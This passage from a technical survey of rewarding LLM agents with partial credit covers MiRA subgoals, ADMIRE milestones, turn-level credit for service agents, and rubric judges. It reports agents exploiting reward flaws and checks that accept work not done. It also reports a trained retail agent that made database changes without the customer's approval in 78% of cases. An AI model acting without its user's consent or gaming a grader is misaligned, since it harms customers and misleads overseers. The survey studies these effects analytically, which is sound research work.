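Real work also offers more ways to earn a milestone without making progress. An agent can learn to trigger a badly chosen milestone, such as opening the right file or keeping the old tests passing, and BEACON's ablations include no milestone of that kind. The closest test of false milestones was its random cuts, which did little damage, but an agent can't learn to trigger a randomly placed cut.

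## Web, phone and desktop agents

ALFWorld returns a fixed message when the agent picks up an apple, so the trainer can easily detect that step. A real website or phone gives no such message when the agent opens the right sales report, so someone has to decide which intermediate states earn partial credit and build a detector for them.

Two published experiments, one on websites and one on phones, compare training with and without partial credit in enough detail to analyze. Agents trained with partial credit did better in both, by about eight percentage points on websites and four on phones. For desktops, the best evidence is a benchmark that reports both partial-credit and full-credit scores for the same agents.

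### Subgoals written by a larger model

In the Google DeepMind study *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma3-12B to use websites. They tested it on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on self-hosted sites that include a forum, a map, an online shop and a copy of GitLab. Their method, MiRA, turns subgoals into rewards.

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a list of subgoals for each task. If the task is to open the first item on a GitLab to-do list, the subgoals are to log in, go to the to-do page, review the list and open the item.
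2. Gemini also checks which subgoals the agent has completed, using the record of its actions and the content of the page.
3. For successful attempts, the trainer converts these checks into a progress label for every step. The label rises in a straight line from one completed subgoal to the next.
4. A separate network, the potential critic, learns to predict the label from the agent's past actions and the current page.
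5. Each step of training then earns r′ = r + α[P(s′) − P(s)], where r is the outcome reward, P is the critic's prediction before and after the step, and α sets the weight.

Suppose the agent completes three subgoals at steps 2, 4 and 6, and finishes at step 9. The label is 1/3 at step 2, 2/3 at step 4 and about 0.87 at step 7. It reaches 1 only at step 9, so the steps after the last subgoal also get credit.

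The added reward resembles the difference of potentials in the 1999 theorem, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply because MiRA's formula leaves out the discount, the critic keeps changing during training, and a failed attempt keeps the credit for the progress it had made when it ended. MiRA also computes advantages with a value network that predicts only final success. A value network that included the added reward would cancel it out, but this one leaves a bonus for any action that raises predicted progress. Wang and colleagues accept losing the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

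### What the subgoal reward adds

The paper's main result is a rise from 6.4% to 43.0%, but most of that came from other parts of the training. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations had already brought Gemma to 30.9%. Six rounds of reinforcement learning followed, with new tasks based on the agent's failures in each round. The researchers repeated this with parts of MiRA removed or changed.

| Version | Success after six rounds |
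|---|---|
| Outcome reward only, no potential critic | about 35% |
| Subgoal reward, different update rule | about 33% |
| Subgoal reward, advantages from single steps only | just over 37% |
| Full MiRA | 43.0% |

Comparing the first and last rows best isolates the effect of the subgoal reward. They differ by eight points, or about 13 of the 165 tasks. The second row replaces MiRA's squared-error update with one based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. That version scored slightly lower than the outcome reward with the squared-error update, so the choice of update rule mattered at least as much as the choice of reward.

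Partial credit also increased the range of tasks the agent could solve. After the last round, MiRA scored 7.5 points higher at pass@8 than the version without subgoals.

The comparison still has confounds. If each version generated new tasks from its own failures, the two arms trained on different tasks after the first round. The researchers also trained the potential critic beforehand on other agents' attempts at 1,237 tasks, with progress labels based on Gemini's checks, an advantage the outcome-reward arm didn't have. The scores are averages over three trials, which may be repeated tests rather than repeated training runs.

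Gemini's subgoals help even without training. When Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on the tasks itself and checked its progress against a list of subgoals, its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%. Part of MiRA's gain may therefore come from Gemini's knowledge of how to plan the tasks, which a cheaper source of subgoals might not provide.

### Milestones taken from successful phone sessions

In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language models, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, to operate an emulated Android phone. The main test, AndroidWorld, has 116 tasks in 20 apps, and a program checks whether each task is complete. A second test, MobileMiniWob++, has 92 short tasks in a single app.

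The ADMIRE method takes its milestones from the agent's own successful attempts. GPT-4o condenses each one into an ordered list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked", and revises the list if the agent later finds a better route. A small text model then compares the description of each action with the next milestone and counts a match if their similarity exceeds 0.75.

In a successful attempt, only the steps that match a milestone earn extra reward. In a failed attempt, every step earns k/K, where k is the number of milestones the attempt reached and K is the number on the list. A step that matches a milestone also earns half its similarity score. The trainer multiplies all milestone rewards by a weight that starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 1% per epoch.

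Suppose a failed attempt reaches two of four milestones. At the starting weight of 0.3, each step earns 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and a matching step with a similarity of 0.8 earns 0.27. With the outcome reward at full weight, every step of a successful attempt earns at least 1. Credit for a failed attempt is deliberately spread over all its steps, including those the agent took after it went wrong.

The researchers compared this with the outcome reward and a process reward in which GPT-4o scored every step. The table gives success rates in percent.

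| Model | Training reward | AndroidWorld | MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None (base model) | 18.1 | 52.1 |
| 3B | Outcome | 26.7 | 55.6 |
| 3B | Process | 27.5 | 54.3 |
| 3B | ADMIRE | 31.0 | 57.6 |
| 7B | None (base model) | 32.8 | 57.6 |
| 7B | Outcome | 39.7 | 51.1 |
| 7B | Process | 36.2 | 58.8 |
| 7B | ADMIRE | 44.0 | 61.1 |

The paper's claimed improvement of more than ten points is over the base models. Compared with the outcome reward, ADMIRE gained 4.3 points on AndroidWorld with each model, or five of the 116 tasks. Even if the two 7B agents had differed on only those five tasks, a five-to-nil split in either direction would occur by chance one time in 16. The 3B model showed a lead of the same size, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

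The results by difficulty suggest how much the scores can vary. The 7B agent trained on the outcome reward solved 52.4% of easy tasks, 21.9% of medium ones and 9.5% of hard ones. That amounts to 42 solved tasks, while the main result amounts to 46. The two sets of figures therefore seem to come from different evaluations, and the gap between them is almost as large as ADMIRE's lead. On the 21 hard tasks, ADMIRE scored 19.0% and the base model 14.3%, a difference of one task (four solved versus three).

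Varying the milestone weight shows the effect of partial credit more directly. The 7B model scored 39.7% on AndroidWorld with the weight at zero, the same as with the outcome reward. It scored 44.0% at 0.3 and stayed well above the zero-weight score up to 0.75, then declined at 0.9. The decline may occur because a matching step in a failed attempt can then earn up to 1.35, more than an ordinary step in a successful attempt.

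In another ablation, removing the k/K reward from failed attempts lowered performance more than any other change to the reward. Adding it to successful attempts also lowered performance. This reward can help only on tasks that the agent has solved at least once, because ADMIRE has no milestones for a task before the first success. After that, it can use the milestones in later groups where every attempt fails.

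### Several routes and uncertain detectors

A list of subgoals describes one way to do a task, but an agent can often find an item by searching, browsing a menu or opening a saved link. Wang and colleagues compared Gemini's subgoal checks with the final result of each attempt. Of the attempts that passed every check, 79% succeeded. Only 60% of successful attempts passed every check, so the other 40% either took a different route or completed a subgoal that the checks missed.

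The share of subgoals completed distinguished successes from failures better than an all-or-nothing rule did. Its AUROC was 0.84, meaning a randomly chosen success would score higher than a randomly chosen failure 84% of the time, with ties counted as half. But partial credit also has to rank failures against one another, which this figure does not measure.

Fixed milestones can also become outdated as the agent improves. Zheng and colleagues tracked a task in a note-taking app and found that, with a fixed list, the agent kept triggering the first two milestones but rarely the later ones, because it had switched to another route. With a revised list, it kept triggering all four. The effect on final success was less clear. Compared with fixed milestones written by people, the adaptive version raised the 7B model's score on AndroidWorld from 41.4% to 44.0% but lowered it on MobileMiniWob++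 from 63.0% to 61.1%.

ADMIRE's matcher makes a fair number of mistakes even though it doesn't have to interpret screenshots. On 500 hand-labeled pairs of milestones and action descriptions, it was right 81.3% of the time at the best threshold, which the researchers chose using the same pairs. GPT-4o was right 85.4% of the time but took about 780 seconds to judge all the pairs, while the matcher, a small model, took 11. These figures measure only whether the two texts match, so they don't count errors where the description matches a milestone but the action failed, such as pressing "Save" when the app rejects the input.

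The matcher checks only for the next milestone on the list. This prevents the agent from skipping ahead, but if the matcher misses a milestone, later ones get no credit unless another action happens to match the missed one. If it failed to recognize one in five completed milestones, an attempt that completed four in order would get credit for all four only about 41% of the time.

A detector that takes little compute can still be the better choice for training. On AndroidWorld, the process reward, for which GPT-4o judged every step, helped the 7B model less than the outcome reward did. It also raised the average time per training epoch from 167 seconds to 388, while ADMIRE took 188. GPT-4o's step scores can reward an action that is correct in itself but doesn't advance the task. A milestone list makes this less likely.

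Reaching the right page can also be mistaken for completing the task. After MiRA training, the agent got stuck partway through about 21% of attempts, down from 33% after supervised fine-tuning, but the share in which it stopped with the wrong result rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues saw this shift in all their trained agents, so the subgoal reward can't be the only cause. They attribute it to the reward for stopping successfully and to a training judge that often accepted the right page without checking the agent's answer. The judge's errors affect the outcome reward too, so comparing that reward with the subgoal reward doesn't show the full harm they do.

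### Web agents trained on outcomes alone

*WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained web agents with only the outcome reward, using the benchmark's own rules to check success. Learning from demonstrations raised a Qwen2.5-3B model's score on WebArena-Lite from 6.1% to 20.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 33.9%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 44.8%, slightly above MiRA's 43.0%, though the Llama model started from a checkpoint released by WebRL, an earlier web-training project. So agents can reach scores in this range without partial credit.

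The outcome reward failed when Wei and colleagues skipped the demonstrations. The Qwen model started at 6.1% and became slightly worse, which they attribute to badly formed actions and very few successes. Partial credit might help here, but they did not try it. MiRA's comparison began near 31%, so it does not show whether subgoals could replace the demonstrations either. Its potential critic learned from successful attempts, and MiRA's researchers warn that the extra reward helps little if the agent can't reach even the first subgoal.

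*WebAgent-R1* includes no runs with dense rewards and mentions rewards for intermediate steps only as a possible extension. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly credits it with finding that sparse outcome rewards work better than dense rewards for web navigation.

### Half the work done, a fifth of the tasks finished

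*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a desktop benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, shows how much higher a partial score can be than the rate of full success. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an email that arrives while it is working.

Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints. The grader applies them to the final state of the computer in any order, so an agent can reach the right result in any way. Programs do most of the grading, and language-model judges account for 11.5% of the total score. To find errors in the grading, two people completed each task, and coding agents looked for ways to earn credit without doing the work. For example, a check on a walking route that examines only the waypoints would also accept a driving route.

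*Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on two computer-use models, gives both scores on the same benchmark. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, assuming that a finished task has a partial score of 100%. "Batched" means the model could take several actions per turn.

| Model | Full completion | Partial completion | Average partial score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
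| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per turn | 18.5% | 49.3% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% |
| Qwen-CUA | 18.5% | 48.4% | 37% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | 41% |

GPT-5.5 and the single-action version of Opus 4.8 have almost the same partial score, but Opus finished 20 tasks and GPT-5.5 finished 14. The gap between partial scores and finished tasks grows on long tasks. None of the models plotted by task length finished a task expected to take a person more than 163 minutes, though partial scores remained high.

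These are evaluation results, so they do not show how training on the partial score would affect an agent. They suggest that such a reward would distinguish between many failed attempts but give little extra credit for finishing. The agents often failed because they forgot a stated constraint, missed new information or did not check their work. If an agent has met 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints, correcting the last error adds less than 0.04 to the partial score but raises the outcome reward from 0 to 1.

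## How credit is spread over the turns of a service agent

Graders usually score customer-service agents by the final state of a database, just as they score the desktop agents in the last section by the final state of a computer. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a common test of this kind. In its retail section, the agent talks to a customer played by another language model and works on a mock store's database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has six tools that read the database and seven that change it.

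A typical request is to exchange an item. The agent has to identify the customer, look up the order, find the replacement product, get the customer's confirmation and record the exchange. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct result. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer certain facts.

Partial credit for such a task requires choosing how to score an unfinished attempt and how to divide that score among the turns. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested these choices separately in *Coverage, Not Targeting*. They found that partial credit beat the outcome reward when it went to every turn, but lost this advantage when it went only to the turns that made visible progress.

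### One batch of attempts for every method

Zhou and colleagues used only retail tasks that the database check can grade on its own. Qwen3-14B made 48 attempts, six at each of eight tasks. For each method, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model on this batch, with a single update and two passes over the batch. Because all the copies learned from the same attempts, exploration can't explain the differences in their scores.

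One copy learned from the outcome reward, and the others learned from the share of required database changes that the agent got right. GRPO turned these scores into one advantage per attempt, and the methods differed in which turns received it.

Suppose an exchange takes five turns and the attempt has an advantage of +1. With even credit, every turn gets +1. With progress-based credit, the turn that recorded the exchange gets +1 and the rest get 0. A control gives the +1 to a random turn instead. If progress-based credit helps by finding the turns that matter, the control should do worse.

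The researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Their main measure is the share of database fields needing a change that end up with the right value, averaged over 19 held-out tasks. Where the paper reports full success on 20 held-out tasks, the table includes that too. The full-success figure for outcome reward is calculated from the paper's reported gap between outcome reward and evenly spread partial credit.

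| Training reward | Turns that receive credit | Share of fields correct | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.522 | 36.7% |
| Outcome reward | All | 0.484 | 35.1% |
| Partial credit | All | 0.563 | 40.3% |
| Partial credit | Turns that made progress | 0.510 | 34.0% |
| Partial credit | Random turns | 0.513 | – |
| Partial credit in three levels | All | 0.560 | – |

Partial credit spread evenly over the turns beat the outcome reward by 0.079. Rounding every partial score to 0, 0.5 or 1 kept 96% of that gain, so rough scores were enough. They mainly had to distinguish attempts that would otherwise all count as failures. On average, 90% of the training groups contained attempts with different rewards under partial credit, compared with 65% under the outcome reward.

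Giving credit only to the turns that made progress eliminated the gain, and giving it to random turns did no worse. But the random-turn version was run with only four seeds, and the 95% interval includes an advantage of up to 0.07 for progress-based credit. The retail experiment is therefore stronger evidence against concentrating credit than against choosing carefully which turns receive it.

### What the database check can see

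The proposed explanation is that the check detects only actions that change the database. In 98% of the attempts, all measurable progress came from a single turn, the final write. But a successful attempt needs a chain of five to eight dependent calls, most of which are look-ups that change nothing. The agent can't record an exchange without the order and product numbers that these look-ups return. Crediting only the write leaves the earlier calls without reinforcement.

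Zhou and colleagues describe this with a ratio they call verifier information density:

V = k / C

Here C is the number of calls in the chain and k is the number whose correctness the check reveals separately. If the check reveals one call in a chain of five to eight, V is between 0.12 and 0.20. An agent that gets credit only for visible progress learns from that fraction of the calls.

To test when concentrated credit helps, the researchers simulated a 12-turn task in which a small network chose an action at each turn. A correct action counted only if all the earlier ones were also correct. They varied V, how much the check revealed along the way, while keeping the total credit per attempt fixed. Concentrated credit scored 0.43 below even credit when the check revealed nothing along the way, and 0.36 above it when the check revealed every step. The two scored the same at V ≈ 0.81. For chains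 of 4 to 10 steps, this break-even value stayed between 0.75 and 0.91.

The 0.8 threshold has not held for a language model. When the researchers used information from the answer key to reveal more of the chain to an 8-billion-parameter model, concentrated credit still did no better than even credit. The simulation shows that incomplete coverage can produce the pattern seen in retail, but it doesn't establish that a developer should switch methods at 0.8.

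### Replications and equal amounts of credit

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) has multi-turn tasks whose checker inspects the system's state after every user turn, but it still reveals only about two of the five or six necessary calls, so V is about 0.4. With Qwen3-8B and eight seeds, full success was 3.6 percentage points lower when credit was placed on the visible steps than when it was spread evenly, and 3.4 points lower when it was placed on random turns.

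The effect also appeared in ToolACE-2-8B, a tool-using model based on Llama 3.1. Over 32 seeds, concentrating credit on visible steps lowered full success by 4.8 points, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 6.3. This is much firmer evidence than the retail result because it comes from more seeds and measures completed tasks.

However, the total credit is also larger under even credit. An attempt with ten turns and an advantage of +1 receives 10 units under even credit and 1 under concentrated credit. In the retail experiment, a cap on the size of each update compensated for this. For ToolACE-2-8B, Zhou and colleagues also ran a 20-seed comparison in which the total was the same for most methods. The table shows each method's success rate relative to spreading a fixed total over all turns.

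| Turns that receive credit | Total credit | Difference in full success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One turn with the most visible progress | Equal | −4.8 |
| About three turns with visible progress | Equal | −1.7 |
| About three random turns | Equal | −0.3 |
| All five or six tool calls | Equal | +1.0 |
| All turns | Equal | 0 |
| All turns, with the full advantage on each | Larger | +3.3 |

When total credit is equal, crediting only one turn clearly hurts. Crediting about three turns hurts slightly at most, and neither of the two differences is statistically clear. Ordinary even credit beat credit for visible steps by 5.0 points in this comparison, but 3.3 of those points, about two thirds, came from the larger total rather than from how concentrated the credit was. Dividing the advantage by the number of turns also gives long attempts less influence, which may explain part of the 3.3 points.

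Crediting each turn with all later progress, as Hu and colleagues did for terminal agents, also gives a look-up a share of the credit for the write it makes possible. On BFCL, Qwen3-8B scored 34.0% with this method, the best of eight methods and 4.5 points above crediting visible steps alone. The comparison used only five seeds, and the method's 2.5-point lead over spreading the same total credit evenly over the turns is within the noise.

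How much even credit helps also depends on the agent's ability. The researchers found no difference between methods for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which completed the chain of look-ups in only 24% of retail attempts, compared with about 70% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Very weak agents are the most likely to need partial credit, so this is an important gap in the evidence.

### One update is a weak basis for calling the outcome reward harmful

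Zhou and colleagues conclude that training with the outcome reward made the retail agent worse than no training. But the main measure favors partial credit, because it counts correct database fields, which is almost exactly what the partial reward rewards. On full success, the outcome-reward agent scored only about 1.6 percentage points below the untrained model, a difference of roughly six in 400 attempts.

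Testing noise is also large. The same untrained model scored between 0.496 and 0.597 on the main measure across the five test sessions. When the researchers retested four of the agents trained with evenly spread partial credit, individual scores changed by −0.04 to +0.16. The researchers compare methods within the same session, which removes noise the methods share but not the randomness of individual conversations. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated retail customer made errors in 40% of conversations, and critical errors in 12%.

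A paired t-test on the five published pairs of scores gives p ≈ 0.09 for the harm from the outcome reward and p ≈ 0.25 for the gain from even partial credit over no training. The evidence that partial credit beats the outcome reward is stronger, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.009 to 0.149 for the difference in scores.

In full training runs, the outcome reward did not always harm retail agents. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained two Qwen3.5 models for 80 steps with the database check as the only reward. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen3 model with a mainly pass-or-fail reward that also penalized, for example, repeated calls or skipping the customer's identity check. The studies used different tasks and different simulated customers, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

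| Study | Starting model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Bao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-2B | 41.2% | 40.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 66.4% | 69.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same model after supervised fine-tuning | 74.3% | 68.1% |

The loss in the last row is a warning, but the reward alone does not explain it. When Wang and colleagues kept the reward and added tasks aimed at the agent's own failures, the fine-tuned model's score rose from 74.3% to 78.1%. They suggest that training on general tasks can make a strong agent repeat calls or exploit flaws in the reward. Neither study included a matched run with partial credit, so partial credit might have produced a larger gain or prevented the loss.

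The database check can also teach an agent not to wait for the customer's approval, without lowering the success rate. When Bao and colleagues hid the customer's "yes" from the agent, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model made the change anyway in 18% of cases, while the trained model did so in 78%. A reward for the share of correct database fields would have the same flaw, because neither reward depends on whether the customer agreed.

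### When even credit penalizes useful calls

When credit is spread evenly over a longer run, useful early work shares the blame for a later mistake, which is the problem CodeLift's snapshots address in code repair. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examined this problem in Qwen2.5-3B, trained on math problems with tools and an outcome reward. Accuracy first rose and then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The agent kept calling tools about as often, but a growing share of the calls failed to run.

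The trainer copied each attempt's final reward to all its turns and then normalized over all the turns in the group. This balances positive and negative credit across turns, but not across the text of the tool calls. Suppose a successful attempt has four turns with 40 tool-call tokens each, and a failed one has six turns with 60 each. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The advantages are +1.22 and −0.82, so the turns balance:

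4 × 1.22 − 6 × 0.82 ≈ 0

For the tool-call tokens, the sum is

160 × 1.22 − 360 × 0.82 ≈ −100

The net effect is to discourage the sampled tool calls, even those that worked. Agents often retry after an error, which adds calls to failed attempts and can worsen the imbalance.

When the average advantage of tool-call tokens is negative, the proposed remedy raises it to zero. It also compares attempts with and without tools, and trains the model again on calls from successful attempts. Together, these changes raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate on the WebShop shopping simulator from 56.8% to 67.2%. The remedy does not reward unfinished tasks, so credit assignment can matter a great deal even when only the outcome is rewarded.

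Bao and colleagues found a larger benefit from judging turns separately. Their agent writes a short note before each action, recording what the customer needs, what is missing and what it has tried. If turns from at least three attempts at a task have matching notes, the trainer compares how those attempts ended. It then adds each turn's result to the credit spread evenly over the whole attempt. The team trained Qwen3.5-2B on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks, with part of the customer's replies hidden. When it could read the full replies, the model completed 84.1% of tasks, compared with 69.0% after ordinary GRPO with the same starting point and the same kind of notes.

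That result fits the coverage explanation, because every turn keeps its even credit and the comparison only adjusts it. The retail experiment replaced the even credit and left most turns with no credit, so its result is not evidence against adding reliable information about individual turns.

### A 14-point loss with several possible causes

Partial credit appeared to do severe harm in experiments by Modecrua and colleagues. They trained agents on airline tasks from the original τ-bench and tested them on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, with four attempts per task. An agent trained on the outcome reward passed 68%, while one trained with rewards for individual turns passed 54%.

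The researchers initially set the turn rewards by intuition. A call that exactly matched the reference solution earned 1, a partial match 0.5 to 0.99, a look-up 0.3, and any other change to the database 0.1. Errors and repeated calls lost points. The table lists the runs for both models. "Calibrated" means that they revised the rewards using the method described below.

| Model | Training reward | Learning rate | Steps | Success |
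|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None | – | – | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome | 0.000003 | 60 | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome, ordinary GRPO | Not given | 480 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome plus intuitive turn rewards | 0.000001 | 187 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome plus calibrated turn rewards | Not given | Not given | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | – | – | 63.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Outcome | 0.000002 | 60 | 64.6% |
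| Qwen3.5-4B | Outcome plus intuitive turn rewards | 0.0000015 | 116 | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Outcome plus calibrated turn rewards | 0.0000005 | 180 | 59.1–66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Outcome plus calibrated turn rewards | 0.000002 | 60 | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Outcome plus calibrated turn rewards, better matching and a new prompt | 0.000002 | 430 | 68.0% |

The researchers attribute about 70% of the 14-point gap between the scores of 68% and 54% to the learning rate, which was three times higher in the outcome-reward run. They attribute another 25% to turn rewards that spread the update over uninformative turns, and 5% to rewards that pushed in the wrong direction. By their estimate, partial credit therefore explains only about four points of the gap.

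The 70% is an estimate, since no run changed only the learning rate. It relies partly on how quickly the agents learned to make correct calls. The share of correct calls grew by 0.63 points per ten steps in the outcome-reward run and by 0.15 in the other. If learning speed were proportional to the learning rate, a third of the rate would give 0.21, close to the observed 0.15. But the slower run also had three times as many steps, and a low learning rate doesn't explain why it ended four points below the untrained model.

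The length of training may explain that decline, since ordinary GRPO with an outcome reward also fell to 54% after 480 steps. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the outcome-reward run declined significantly after step 70, but the table lists its score at step 60. The run with intuitive turn rewards reached step 116, so the table compares an agent from before a decline with one that may have passed the same point. The turn rewards may still account for part of the lower score, but these runs can't show how much.

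A separate problem with the 25% attribution is that the published formula gives every turn of an attempt the same advantage when only the outcome is rewarded. According to the paper, though, the outcome-reward run concentrated its updates on informative calls and left 27.5% of turns without a signal. The run could not have favored some turns in this way unless it also rewarded individual calls.

### Setting turn rewards from their link to success

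The calibration method replaces intuition with measurements from earlier attempts.

1. Collect a set of attempts and sort the calls by type, such as exact match, look-up or error.
2. For each type, measure the correlation between its presence in an attempt and final success.
3. Set its reward in proportion to that correlation, or to zero if the correlation is weak.
4. Compute the resulting advantages and check that each type gets the intended sign. If not, adjust the rewards and repeat.

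In 5,952 attempts, exact matches with the reference were far more common in successes than in failures. Look-ups were equally common in both, so the researchers cut the reward for them from 0.3 to 0. They also lowered the reward from +0.1 to −0.1 for database changes that did not match the reference. Improving the comparison of call arguments removed 23.5% of the false matches.

A look-up can be essential and still not correlate with success, because nearly every attempt includes it. The method handles this by passing later rewards back to earlier turns, multiplied by 0.9 for each turn, so a look-up can still earn credit when its own reward is zero. For example, a look-up three turns before a correct write gets 0.9³, or about 0.73, of the credit for that write. The method that scored highest on BFCL is similar.

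In an exploratory run, Bao and colleagues added a turn reward for the accuracy of the agent's notes. Within a group, this score had almost no correlation with completing the task (between −0.07 and +0.04). It reversed the sign of the advantage for 13% to 17% of attempts, and the agent's reward during training was 6.6 points lower than in a matching run. Measuring the correlation before training would have exposed the problem.

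For the airline agents, the evidence that calibrated partial credit beats the outcome reward is weak. The larger model scored 69.5% with calibrated partial credit and 68.0% with the outcome reward, a difference of three attempts out of 200. The smaller model's headline score of 66.7% is the top of a range and comes from a run with a quarter of the learning rate and three times the steps of the outcome-reward run. In one pair of runs in the table with the same learning rate, number of steps and penalty for drifting from the starting model, the agent with calibrated turn rewards scored 62.0% and the agent with the outcome reward scored 64.6%.

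## Checklists and rubrics scored by a language model

Modecrua and colleagues could set their turn rewards from data because a database check showed which attempts had succeeded. Much of a service agent's work can't be checked by a program, such as whether the agent asked the right clarifying question or offered a sensible alternative when it couldn't meet a request. A checklist reward can cover this kind of work by having a language model judge it against a list, which many papers call a rubric.

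Training with criteria scored by a language model judge has improved agents in several experiments, including some where tests still determined which attempts counted as successes. But when the judge's score was the whole reward, it sometimes kept rising long after the answers had stopped improving.

### A checklist made from a finished dialogue

*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use tools, without any final check. The training started from synthetic dialogues that record an agent's tool calls and their results but come with no working tools.

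1. GPT-5 reads a finished dialogue and writes a checklist for each turn. An item has a yes-or-no question, conditions for passing and failing, a weight, and a pointer to the passage it is based on. It may also have prerequisites. The weights in a turn add up to 1, and the labeling costs about $0.10 per dialogue.
2. In training, the agent receives the user's first message. If it makes a tool call that appears in the original dialogue, the simulator returns the recorded result. For any other call, a language model invents a plausible one.
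3. After every step, the judge marks which items the agent has satisfied. The judge is a fairly small model, with 30 billion parameters of which it uses 3 billion per token.
4. An item earns its weight the first time it passes, provided its prerequisites had already passed.
5. When the agent replies to the user, the trainer looks at the items marked as required. If one has failed, the attempt ends. Otherwise the agent receives the next user message from the original dialogue.

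The attempt has to end early because the user's messages are fixed. In one dialogue, the payment for a van exceeds the user's $500 target. The agent meets a required item, with a weight of 0.2, if it suggests something cheaper instead of writing a caption. If it writes the caption anyway, the user's next recorded message may no longer fit the conversation.

The reward for an attempt is its average score per turn. The published formula divides by the number of turns in the attempt, and if that excludes turns the agent never reached, ending early can raise the score. An agent whose attempt ends in the first turn, where it misses only a required item worth 0.2, would score 0.8. An agent that completes the first turn and earns half of the second would score 0.75, although it got further. Dividing by the number of turns in the original dialogue would avoid this.

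### Better than imitating the same dialogues

Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 8,000 dialogues. They then trained it on another 8,000 dialogues of greater complexity, using either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with checklists. The table gives benchmark scores.

| Model | τ²-Bench | BFCL, multi-turn | BFCL, web search | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first fine-tuning | 18.59 | 19.37 | 14.00 | 56.19 |
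| After more fine-tuning | 18.36 | 26.75 | 13.50 | 55.32 |
| After checklist training | 26.76 | 36.50 | 27.50 | 68.20 |
| The judge model itself | 32.03 | 34.25 | 20.50 | 65.24 |

Checklist training gained 8 to 14 points over imitating the same dialogues. The benchmarks have their own graders, so the agent can't have earned these gains just by learning to score well with the judge. The agent also outscored the judge on three of the four measures, which suggests that a model can usefully judge work it does less well. With a stronger starting model and 5,000 dialogues designed to resemble τ²-Bench, checklist training raised the average score on that benchmark from 32.0% to 41.4%, while imitation reached only 32.8%.

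None of these comparisons includes reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, so they can't separate the effect of partial credit from the effect of reinforcement learning. Training another agent with the same checklist, but with a reward of 1 if it satisfies every item in the dialogue and 0 otherwise, would show how much partial credit helps.

### Credit for single steps learns fast and then collapses

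CM2 also varied how finely it assigned the checklist reward. One version gave every step of an attempt the same advantage, another compared attempts turn by turn, and a third gave separate credit to each step. In the third, a checklist item's credit went to every step between when its prerequisites were met and when it passed.

The step-level version learned fastest, followed by the turn-level version. Both later collapsed, the step-level version earlier and more severely. The version with one advantage per attempt started slowly but kept improving, so Zhang and colleagues used it for their main results. They also found that groups of 48 attempts earned higher rewards than groups of 24.

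They blame noise from the judge and the simulated tools. If the judge gets each item wrong 10% of the time, at random, the error has a standard deviation of 0.3 for a single item but only about 0.07 for the average of 20 equally weighted items. When single steps get their own credit, the training update uses scores with the larger error.

Zhou and colleagues also found that spreading credit over a whole attempt worked better, but they attributed this to the database check, which could detect only one of the necessary calls. The CM2 comparison is weaker evidence about task completion, because it measures the checklist reward on validation dialogues rather than full success. It does show that training lowered the judged score it was meant to raise.

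### Rubrics choose the actions and tests choose the attempts

Where tests exist, a judge can supplement them. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, did this for code repair with a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, and a judge scores each one from 0 to 4 on four equally weighted rubrics:

- **Workflow:** running the existing tests, reproducing the bug before editing, and testing again afterward.
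- **Information:** taking actions likely to reveal the cause or advance the repair.
- **Strategy:** using earlier findings to narrow down the problem.
- **Errors:** avoiding invalid commands, repeated failures and irrelevant actions.

The agent carries out only the action with the highest total score. For example, the judge scored viewing the first 400 lines of a file higher than viewing the first 200. When the attempt ends, the trainer runs the tests and discards the attempt if it fails. The trainer then fine-tunes the model on 500 successful attempts.

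This is rejection fine-tuning, not online reinforcement learning, and a failed attempt earns nothing however well it scored on the rubrics. The rubrics therefore can't teach the model that a tidy failure is as good as a repair. They only change which successes it learns from. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified:

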